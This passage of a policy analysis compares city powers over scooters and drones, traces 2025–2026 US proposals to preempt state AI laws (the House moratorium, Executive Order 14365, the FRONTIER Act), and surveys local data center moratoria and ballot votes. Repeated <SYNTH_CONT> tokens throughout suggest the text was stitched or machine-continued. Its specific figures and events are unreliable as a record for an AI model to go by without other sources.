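In November 2021, Miami's commissioners ended the city's scooter trial and gave companies about a day to remove their scooters from the streets. The commissioners soon voted to bring the scooters back under stricter rules, including a helmet requirement. They could choose this middle option because state law still allowed it.

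Scooter companies sought state laws that would limit cities' power over scooters. A 2019 California bill, AB 1112, would have kept local authorities from imposing "unduly restrictive" requirements on the companies, but it didn't become law. New York's 2020 law instead banned scooter rentals by default, allowing them only where a local government authorizes them and never in Manhattan. New York City used this authority to begin a trial in the Bronx in 2021.

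States could therefore preempt city scooter rules, but they never did so as broadly as the federal government controls airspace. The next table compares what a typical American city can do about drones and scooters where its state has not intervened.

| Instrument | Rental scooters | Delivery drones |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | For each operator | For the launch site, through zoning |
| Cap | On the number of vehicles | Probably not on the number of flights |
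| Fee for each trip | Yes | Probably not, if it significantly affects an air carrier's prices |
| Speed limits and required geofencing | Yes | No, if the purpose is safety or efficient use of airspace |
| Limits on hours | Yes | Uncertain, even as a zoning condition |
| Rules on stopping places | Parking zones and racks | Takeoff and landing sites |
| Full ban | Yes | Not on flights, and uncertain for launch sites |

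### How far the comparison goes

Portland offers the closest comparison because it dealt with both technologies. It responded to scooters with a limited trial and to drones with a proposed moratorium. The city could cap the scooter fleet, charge for each trip and end the trial after 120 days. If it approved a drone base, it probably couldn't limit the number of flights, and the approval might be hard to withdraw. A cautious council therefore had more reason to refuse drones at the start.

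But the city's politics had also changed. By 2026, Portland had replaced its five-member council of 2018 with one of 12 members elected from districts, some of whom represented the warehouse's neighbors. The moratorium was meant to allow time to write intermediate rules, just as San Francisco ordered scooters removed before it issued permits. Cities looked about equally strict in the first months of each technology. Rental scooters have had eight years to settle into permanent programs, while delivery drones are only now reaching most cities.

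The physical risks also differ. Scooters mostly injure their riders, who have chosen to use them, although they also hit or trip pedestrians. A falling drone can hit a bystander. In November 2026 an Amazon drone caught on utility lines in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and crashed into a garage, according to Kaye. A collision with a passenger plane could be far worse, which is a good reason to have one authority in charge of the airspace. The federal limits on cities are therefore partly a response to the technology's risks, so a comparison of drones and scooters can't treat the difference in cities' options as randomly assigned.

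Scooters also stand on public sidewalks, which cities own and already manage. City staff can count them, photograph badly parked ones and take them away. A drone takes off from private land and flies overhead, so a resident may not know whose it is. Even without federal preemption, a drone cap would be harder for a city to check than a scooter cap, unless companies shared their flight data.

Bird, Lime and Spin put their scooters on the streets first and negotiated later, which forced San Francisco to respond. Amazon applied for approval in Westborough and Portland but backed out when residents objected, before either place had to decide whether to approve a site. As a result, no company has yet challenged the two places' strict measures in court, and there is not yet a large group of customers who would miss the service. Scooters already had many riders when many cities wrote their rules,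 which gave officials a reason to keep some of the scooters.

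## Proposals to freeze or override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Cities could cap scooters because Congress and most states left them free to do so. States had much the same freedom to regulate artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026, because no federal statute generally displaced their AI laws. In the first half of 2025, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by Built In, a technology news site.

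Republican leaders in Congress and the White House tried repeatedly to narrow states' freedom to regulate AI. Their proposals differed in how many regulatory options they would have taken from states and whether they offered a federal rule in return.

### The ten-year House moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201(c), a moratorium on state AI laws, would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included statistical software that scores job applicants or borrowers, so the moratorium covered far more than chatbots.

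The section's exceptions let a state enforce a law whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI, or to speed up permits, zoning and procurement for it. A state could also apply a general requirement to AI if the requirement treated comparable products without AI the same way. So a state could still have used the law that covers human loan officers to sue a lender whose software discriminated, but it could not have required an audit, a warning or a published safety plan specifically for AI.

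The last exception covered any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. A state could not have fined a company in a civil case for failing to disclose that a caller was a machine, but it could have made the same failure a crime. A legislature could therefore have kept a moderate rule only by attaching a severe penalty to it. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt and rarely charge companies over small faults, so many of these rules would probably have gone unenforced.

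Congress offered no federal AI rule in exchange. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), which defends a later bill, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, writes that the moratorium would have replaced state laws with essentially nothing. This was the kind of null preemption that Nash had warned about, on a larger scale.

### Broadband money and the 99 to 1 vote

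Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Byrd Rule bars provisions from a reconciliation bill if their budget effects are merely incidental to their policy effects. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tried to satisfy the rule by tying the moratorium to broadband funding, according to Mondaq's *Trump Signs EO on AI Cybersecurity and Senate Floats New Approach*.

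Under the Senate version, a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money, but it was unclear how much it would lose. Cruz said that the condition applied only to a new $500 million fund, which would come to about $9 million each if the 56 eligible states and territories shared it equally. Opponents thought the text also put at risk states' shares of an existing $42 billion program, including about $3.3 billion due to Texas. A large state could easily have given up $9 million to keep all its regulatory options, but few governors would have refused $3.3 billion.

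In late June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a milder version. It would have lasted five years and exempted laws on children's online safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Tennessee had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it, with Cruz in favor and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

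### Whether Congress had only two options

The budget procedure largely ruled out one important middle option, pairing the freeze with a federal standard. Detailed AI safety rules have little to do with the federal budget, so a reconciliation bill could hardly contain them. Cruz could still adjust the length of the freeze, its exemptions and the money at stake. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the moratorium would eliminate state rules "with no federal alternative".

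Suppose senators expect state laws to settle at 0.3 on the stringency scale. A freeze without a federal rule puts stringency at 0, so only senators with an ideal below 0.15 prefer it. Every senator with an ideal below 0.25 would prefer a federal ceiling of 0.2 to the state laws. If ideals are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, replacing the freeze with the ceiling raises support from 12.5 percent to 37.5 percent. Some senators would also value a uniform rule for its own sake, which would raise support further.

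But other middle options failed in the Senate. The Blackburn deal would have halved the length of the freeze and exempted popular state laws. It collapsed before senators voted on it, partly because its burden test might have let companies challenge the laws that the exemptions were meant to protect.

All 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported the amendment to strike the provision, so it needed only four Republican votes. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine sponsored it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had long promised to vote against the moratorium. Cruz's own vote suggests that once the amendment was clearly going to pass, Republicans had nothing to gain by defending an unpopular provision.

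Republican senators were also under pressure from home. On June 27, 2025, several Republican governors sent the Senate majority leader a letter about the bill, which is included in a U.S. House hearing record from that September. Governors of either party have reason to defend state powers, whatever Congress offers instead. So the lack of a federal rule probably lost the moratorium some votes, perhaps enough to defeat it, but the landslide is better explained by senators joining the winning side.

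### Executive Order 14365 and the White House framework

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. In September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced H.R. 5388, the U.S. House's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). It combined a temporary moratorium on certain state laws with a requirement that the federal government write an action plan. Because the plan would not bind companies, the bill still came close to freezing state laws without putting a federal rule in their place.

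By November, Republicans were considering attaching a moratorium to the annual defense bill, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Congress passed the defense bill without the moratorium, and on December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so every state kept its legal powers, but the order made using them riskier. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some of their remaining broadband funding. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on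 deceptive practices overrides state AI laws.

Trump also ordered two White House advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules. The draft had to leave in place state laws on child safety, on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and on data centers and other computing infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms. The advisers could exempt other topics too.

The White House published its recommendations in March 2026. They would bar states from regulating the development of AI models, penalizing a developer for a third party's illegal use of a model, or unduly burdening people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. States would keep their general laws against fraud and child abuse, their zoning powers (including the power to refuse a data center) and control over their own use of AI. The White House also asked Congress for some federal protections,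 for example for children, but opposed creating a new federal agency to regulate AI.

### The Great American AI Act draft

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its skill at finding software flaws in April 2026, Trump administration officials, who had mostly dismissed the national security risks of AI, began to take them more seriously, as Bullock describes. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

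Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included a federal rule. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. They would also hire private assessors, licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the center's budget as $15 million, which the draft would have raised to $100 million a year.

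In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Trahan's office listed the laws affected. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce. California would lose its requirement that developers post summaries of their training data, except for frontier AI, and part of its law on marking AI-generated images, audio and video. The federal government would write voluntary standards for marking instead.

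States could still regulate what happened after a developer released a model, including how businesses sold and used it. They would also keep product liability claims and general laws on civil rights, employment and privacy.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the harm from its "sweeping preemption" would outweigh the good in the rest of it. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, in the newsletter Out of Control, replied that Bullock had overlooked the word "model". Only a few companies train large models, while perhaps millions of people build products on top of them, and most state AI laws concern those products.

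The two analyses disagree about particular laws. Texas prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Bullock considers this a rule on development, which the draft would override. Out of Control answers that the Texas law concerns a finished system, and that the state's attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Bullock also worries that courts might look at a law's effects, in which case the draft would override a chatbot safety rule that companies could meet only by retraining a model. Out of Control points to Idaho's chatbot law, which requires disclosures, protocols for suicidal users and protections for minors. An operator can comply by using filters, instructions to the model and parental controls, without retraining the model.

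The wording favors the narrower reading for most state laws, since a law about hiring software does not "specifically" regulate model training. But Out of Control concedes that the draft would displace the frontier safety laws, parts of California's training-data law and a California privacy rule on training automated decision tools. These laws are few, but the frontier laws are the ones meant to prevent catastrophes, and states would have no power to make rules on that subject for three years.

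Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into a federal ceiling. That is accurate for frontier safety, where the draft's federal duties would be both the minimum and the maximum.

### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and the reporting of safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California,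 New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. The preemption has no expiry date.

States would keep laws that don't single out AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on their own use of AI. The clause also leaves out strong measures such as special liability rules for AI catastrophes, caps on the computing power used in training, and flat bans on releasing certain kinds of models, because these are not disclosure, audit or reporting duties. A state could not require a developer to get outside certification before releasing a model, because the clause covers certification, but it might be able to ban the release.

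This resembles the legal position of Dryden, the New York town that could ban gas drilling but not set standards for wells. The resemblance is imperfect, because liability and technical standards would also seem to survive. A court could also strike down a state ban on frontier models, either because it conflicted with the federal scheme, even though Section 9(b) didn't mention it, or because it burdened interstate commerce too heavily. The bill's sponsors may not have intended to leave bans available. Still, the clause most clearly displaces the milder measures, which are the ones states had adopted.

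The federal requirements that would replace them don't all apply to every developer affected by the clause. All frontier developers, those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, would have to publish reports on new models and report serious incidents. Only developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would need safety plans and yearly audits. Only those above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would need verification by a licensed assessor. States could not fill these gaps by requiring smaller frontier developers to hire auditors. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if training became much cheaper.

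It is less clear whether states could regulate developers below the 10²⁶ threshold. The clause applies to anyone who builds an AI model, but the bill defines catastrophic risk only in relation to frontier models. A court might conclude that the clause does not cover rules about smaller models, or that Congress had decided such models needed no rules.

States could help enforce the federal rule but not change it. A state attorney general who opted in would receive reports and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. If the federal government sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to pause until the federal case ended. The federal government would also gain the power to restrict a dangerous model or require corrections.

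Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption clause and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. State laws that protect employees who report dangers would probably survive, because whistleblowing isn't one of the three areas the clause covers.

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision makes the federal requirements a floor, so states could adopt stricter ones. This would drop much of what Obernolte had sought. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, had described the July version as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws.

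### What each text would leave to the states

| Text | Instruments removed from states | Instruments left | Federal rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific civil rules, for ten years | General laws, criminal penalties, laws that help AI spread | None |
| Senate version, June 2025 | The same kinds of rules, if the state took the broadband money | Everything, if it refused the money | None |
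| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None directly | All, at the risk of lawsuits and lost funds | None, but it asked agencies to consider standards |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on model development, developers' liability for others' crimes, undue burdens on lawful use | General laws, zoning, the state's own use of AI | Some protections, no new AI regulator |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules specifically on model development, for three years | Rules on deployment and use, general laws, enforcement of the federal rule | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, licensed assessors |
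| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Rules on use, child safety, general laws, apparently liability and bans | Similar duties, with lighter ones for smaller developers |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | All stricter rules | The federal duties, as a minimum |

Over 18 months the proposals changed from a broad freeze on state AI laws, with no federal rule to replace them, to a minimum federal rule that left out the freeze. The later proposals had sponsors in both parties, which is some evidence that the lack of a federal rule had reduced support for the moratorium. But officials had also become more worried about AI by then, so the change in the proposals can't explain the whole difference in support.

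### What states choose with a full set of options

The count of more than 100 laws in early 2025 includes everything from studies to prohibitions, so it is a poor measure of how strict states were. The policy instruments in some of the best-known laws are more informative.

| Instrument | State law |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | California developers publish summaries of training data and, at the frontier, their plans for catastrophic risks |
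| Labeling | Large AI companies mark images, audio and video that their systems generate in California |
| Outside audit | Illinois requires audits of the largest frontier developers |
| Duties for operators | Idaho chatbot companies make disclosures and follow protocols for suicidal users |
| Ban on a narrow use | Illinois forbids AI systems to provide therapy on their own |

None of these laws bans general-purpose AI or the training of frontier models. States that used bans banned only particular uses, which is a middle option between banning and allowing the technology as a whole.

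California shows how having a range of regulatory options can lead to a law after a stricter bill fails. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut the models down and exposed the developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have barred California from enforcing SB 53 unless the state made it a criminal law.

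These choices don't prove that states would have banned AI if they had lost their middle options. The threshold model predicts that governments that prefer light regulation would allow it instead, and most of these laws are mild. If states could only have banned or allowed frontier models, nearly all would probably have allowed them. Companies' lobbying and the threat of federal lawsuits may also have kept the laws mild.

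### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado replaced one intermediate rule with a lighter one. Its 2024 law covered AI used in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Companies that built or used such systems had to assess their effects, notify people and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They failed to agree on a revision in 2025 and postponed the start date from February to the end of June 2026.

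Executive Order 14365 singled out the Colorado law, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state. That May, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189.

The new law covers technology that processes personal data and produces outputs used to make, guide or assist decisions about individuals. It still puts duties on developers and on businesses that use their tools, but it relies more on notices, documentation and human review than on a general duty to prevent discrimination.

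The suits probably made legislators more willing to settle and may have determined the timing. But Polis had wanted changes since 2024, business groups had opposed the law from the start, and the legislature had already delayed it once, so the new law might have looked much the same without the suits. Colorado could respond to this pressure by weakening its rule, whereas a state under the House moratorium would have had to stop enforcing its own. If Colorado's ideal was, say, 0.25, the lighter law would fit it well, and if the state could only have banned automated decisions or left them alone, it would almost certainly have ended up with no rule.

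### One national rule or fifty

The first argument for a national rule is the cost of complying with fifty sets of definitions, which ICLE pointed to and which is harder for small companies to bear. Trahan's office criticized California's training-data law for applying to startups and volunteer projects as well as to the largest laboratories.

ICLE's other argument was that one strict state can set the rule for the others. A company trains a large model once, for all its customers, and can't easily train a different one for each state. If three states set rules at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the stringency scale, and a company can obey all three by following the strictest, the 0.5 rule in effect applies everywhere. People in the other states then get the benefits and drawbacks of a rule their legislators didn't choose. A federal ceiling would give them a say through Congress.

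This argument is strong for training and much weaker for use. A company can turn off a chatbot feature in one state or change the notice it sends to job applicants there. This difference supports the Great American AI Act draft's line between model development and deployment. It supports the 2025 moratorium much less, because the moratorium would have stopped a state from regulating a hiring tool used only by employers in that state.

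The cost of a patchwork also depends on how much the state laws differ. New York amended its frontier law to bring it closer to California's. New York still requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Complying costs more when one state requires what another forbids, which the frontier laws don't do.

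Supporters of state action answer that states learn by trying different rules. The federal drafts support this view. Trahan's office described the June draft as raising leading state laws to national standards, and California passed its frontier law after the Senate had struck the moratorium. A freeze in 2025 would have removed the state laws that Congress later copied. The evidence that these laws work is weaker, because companies have complied with them for less than a year, and a law against rare catastrophes may show no measurable benefit for a long time. Carson makes a different argument, that state lawmakers have protected families from technology companies while Congress stalled.

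Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Institute for Law and AI draw on the history of preemption to argue for narrow, gradual steps. Congress has often waited for states to act, learned which rules conflicted, and then overridden only those. By 2003, for example, more than 30 states had laws on commercial email, and a strict California law was about to require companies to get consent before sending it. Congress overrode these laws with a federal rule that let recipients opt out, but it kept state laws against false or deceptive messages. Critics thought the federal rule was too weak, so narrow preemption doesn't guarantee a good federal standard.

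Congress found a middle option between one national standard and fifty state standards when it regulated car emissions. California regulated tailpipe emissions before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress stopped other states from setting their own standards but let California seek permission for stricter ones, and in 1977 it let other states copy California's. Carmakers therefore faced two sets of standards. Congress could do the same for frontier AI by letting states choose between the federal rule and one stricter alternative. This would reduce compliance costs almost as much as a single rule, while letting states choose the stricter rule if the federal one is weak.

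A temporary freeze may become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. The tax ban was popular with consumers, which a freeze on AI safety laws may not be, but the precedent is still relevant to the June draft's three-year limit. Trahan's office argued that the limit would force Congress to stay involved. The limit would also restore state powers if Congress did nothing, but a Congress that couldn't agree on a better rule might find it easier to renew the freeze than to let it lapse.

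### The position in early December 2026

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. House leaders referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending there. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take control in January. Trahan switched from a ceiling to a floor 16 days after the election. This fits the agenda-setter model, in which a bill's author has reason to offer less preemption once her own party is about to decide which bills reach a vote. Pressure from safety groups, which had been building since June, may also have contributed. The new majority can't impose a floor alone, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. In June, when Republicans controlled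 Congress and the White House, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preempting state AI laws would require a bipartisan deal.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state AI laws in place but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. Executive Order 14365 remains in force, so the Justice Department can keep suing states. New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

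## Local bans on data centers

While Congress and the states argued over who may regulate AI models, hundreds of towns and counties restricted data centers, the buildings where the models run. A data center is a warehouse full of servers with its own cooling equipment and backup power. Technology companies are building many for AI that have at least 5,000 servers, the size that the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research group in New York, classes as hyperscale.

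A town can do very little about AI itself. A company can train a model in another state, and residents can use it over the internet. A few big cities regulate particular uses, as New York City does with hiring software, but a small town could hardly inspect a model or order its developer to change it. A data center, however, needs land, and in most of the country local governments decide what owners may build on their land. Federal proposals have mostly left this power in place, including Executive Order 14365, which made an exception for state laws on data centers.

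### From permission to prohibition

If a town's zoning code lists data centers as an allowed use in an industrial district, they are a "by-right" use there. Town staff must then approve any data center that meets the ordinary standards for things like height and drainage, even if neighbors object. The developer may also gain a vested right to build under the rules that applied when it got its permit. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after the county confirmed that the use was by right. A data center of that size would draw about as much power as 600,000 American homes. The developer has sued to overturn the county's later moratorium, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

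A stricter tool is the conditional use permit. The town still allows data centers, but a board considers each one after a public hearing and can attach conditions, for example on noise or distance from homes. Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia have moved data centers from by-right to conditional use, according to Tech Policy Press. Urbano (2026) reported in *Data Centers* that neighboring Prince William County began to do the same in September 2026. Anchorage, Alaska, chose conditional permits instead of a moratorium. Developers there may build only in commercial and industrial zones and must show that the utilities have enough capacity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

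Towns can also bargain. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits, plus hiring and wage targets, in return for a proposed data center, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

A building moratorium, which halts new approvals, usually lasts six to twelve months. An outright ban removes data centers from the permitted uses in every district. A town can also choose a middle option by banning them only in some districts or above a certain size.

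Many localities can therefore use most of the stringency scale, but some lack particular powers. Counties in Texas generally have no zoning power. According to Columbia Law School, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2001 that a town's power to enact a zoning ordinance doesn't necessarily include the power to suspend one. A town there may be able to write conditions but not to pause building while it writes them.

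The most important gap concerns electricity. Residents often fear that data centers will raise their bills, but state commissions set most utilities' rates. A town can refuse a data center, but it usually can't make the data center pay for new power lines. Refusing also doesn't protect the town's residents if a neighbor accepts the project, because a large new customer can raise bills across a utility's service area, as AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* explains. A developer that met opposition in Memphis moved its project across the state line.

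### How many places have acted

Nobody has an exact count of local data center moratoria because the trackers cover different things. Moratorium Nation (2026), a public dataset, listed 222 adopted or proposed moratoria in 30 states in April, of which 148 were in force, but it also covers solar farms, wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining. By early August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centers, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

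The National League of Cities, which represents municipalities, counted only 76 localities that had at least attempted a pause or ban by August. That list was clearly incomplete, since a Georgia Tech tracker found almost 40 local pauses in Georgia alone. The same month, Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a count of more than 530 local laws that banned or restricted data centers, including laws milder than a pause. In October, Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counted only pauses and bans.

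*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), the most careful count by place, found 617 dated restrictions on data centers through October 2026. It identified 445 counties, about one in seven nationwide, where a local government had adopted a restriction.

Few of these measures were permanent bans. The League listed three, in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri. Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban in September. Aton describes most of the others as pauses that give officials time to write standards.

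### What voters approved

Voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026 through November 4 and favored tighter control in 46 of them, according to Ballotpedia figures reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Forty-one of the votes took place on November 3, and *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks them down.

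| Outcome on November 3 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Voters approved a full ban | 5 |
| Voters approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Voters approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Voters approved conditions (zoning rules, voter approval, financial guarantees) | 5 |
| Voters approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Voters rejected a proposal that favored data centers | 13 |
| Voters rejected a new review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

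Of the 25 binding limits that voters approved, 17 were bans, three were pauses and five were conditions. The six earlier votes included Monterey Park's ban, which 88 percent of voters supported, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). They also included a condition in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66 percent of voters voted to require a public vote before the city creates a special tax district for a project costing $10 million or more.

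Full and partial bans are hard to tell apart. Bonatesta counts a ban with narrow exceptions as partial and finds three full bans in Ohio, while *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans. Four other Ohio cities banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, one thirtieth of the size of the Chatham County project. A hospital or bank could still build a server building in those cities, so the limit is a middle option for data centers in general but a ban for the largest AI projects.

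### State laws and New York's pause

State legislatures mostly chose milder measures than bans. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, tracked 473 state and federal bills for an environmental justice group. About 11 percent offered new or larger incentives to build data centers, down from 32 percent of the 308 bills in an earlier review. By the end of July, states had enacted 47 of these bills. Of those 47, 16 imposed new regulations, nine cut existing incentives, and 12 called for studies or data collection.

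Several of these laws deal with costs that towns can't control. Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey passed laws to protect electricity customers. Pennsylvania requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet environmental standards and get the local government's consent.

Moratorium bills did much worse. By August, legislators had introduced them in at least 15 states. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a bill in June to pause permits for one year for data centers expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed an executive order on July 14 that pauses state environmental permits for up to a year, but only for sites of 50 megawatts or more.

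During New York's pause, the state's Department of Public Service will study the effects on energy, water and air, and officials will write a framework for local negotiations over jobs and payments. Governor Hochul had several thresholds to choose from and picked a looser one than the legislature had. Although she had many options, she still used a temporary ban for the largest projects, making New York the first state to impose such a pause.

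### Time to write rules

*Moratorium Nation* attributes the surge in local pauses in early 2026 to proposals for large data centers reaching communities that had no zoning rules for them. Eagan, Minnesota, adopted a one-year pause in February because it needed time to assess its regulations, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*.

In the threshold model, even a fairly lenient town might pause data center approvals. Suppose a town's ideal stringency is 0.4, and a data center would run for 30 years under the rules in force when the town approved it. If the town approves it now without special rules, the town's loss is 0.16 a year, or 4.8 in total. If the town pauses for one year and then sets its ideal rule, its total loss is 0.36. A permanent ban produces a loss of 10.8 over the same 30 years. On these assumptions, every town with an ideal above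 about 0.15 should pause rather than approve at once.

However, the developer may give up during the pause, which turns the pause into a ban. The town in this example should pause only if the chance of losing the project permanently is below about 43 percent. Many towns that pause might therefore welcome a data center on the right terms, so the number of pauses is a poor measure of hostility to data centers.

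Towns had suitable rules to work from. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) lists 17 public guides, including model ordinances for Kentucky and Pennsylvania and a 2024 guide from the Urban Land Institute, a real estate research group. A town still has to adapt the rules, hold hearings and pass them. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August to write its rules. On November 9 its council debated them for more than three hours and sent part of the package back to the planning commission.

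Some pauses had little to do with writing rules. Three days after the election, Boise's mayor, Lauren McLean, proposed a moratorium on "mega data centers", and the council approved it the next week. The city had no applications for one. McLean said they "don't belong anywhere in Idaho", which suggests an ideal close to 1.

### The effect of yes-or-no ballots

Nearly 500 communities had adopted a moratorium or ban on data centers by early October, but voters had decided only six ballot measures before November 3. Councils and county boards, which can amend their own proposals, adopted nearly all of the pauses, so ballot measures can't explain most of them.

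But ballots may help explain permanent bans. The League found three permanent bans among 76 localities, whereas on a single day voters approved 17 full or partial bans and only three pauses. In the agenda-setter model, a drafter who wants strict rules proposes the strictest one the deciding voter will accept. People who collect signatures against data centers probably want strict rules.

Voters can only answer yes or no to a ballot measure, but its drafters can propose conditions instead of a ban. Grove City, Ohio, approved a measure that requires a public vote on developments using more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and sets standards for their effects on the community. In Massachusetts, a proposed statewide initiative would let a data center get a local permit only if it met conditions on electricity costs, water and drought planning, and if two-thirds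 of local voters approved it. The petition is for the 2028 ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval*.

Distrust of local officials is another reason to prefer a ban. Conditions work only if a council enforces them and doesn't later relax them. Amy Wong, an organizer in Monterey Park, praised the city's vote because "future city councils cannot overturn" the ban, according to Governing. The developer had already withdrawn in March, so voters were mainly binding future officials. The lobbying firm MultiState links the Maine governor's veto to a wider turn toward local ballot measures.

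In Mason, Michigan, the city council passed an ordinance regulating data centers, and residents who thought it too weak submitted 700 signatures for a referendum to overturn it. Voters could have kept or repealed the ordinance but not strengthened it, and it would have been on hold for about five months until the vote. In March 2026 the council repealed the ordinance by 4 votes to 2, because that left members free to pass another one, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

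### Whether opponents are aiming at AI

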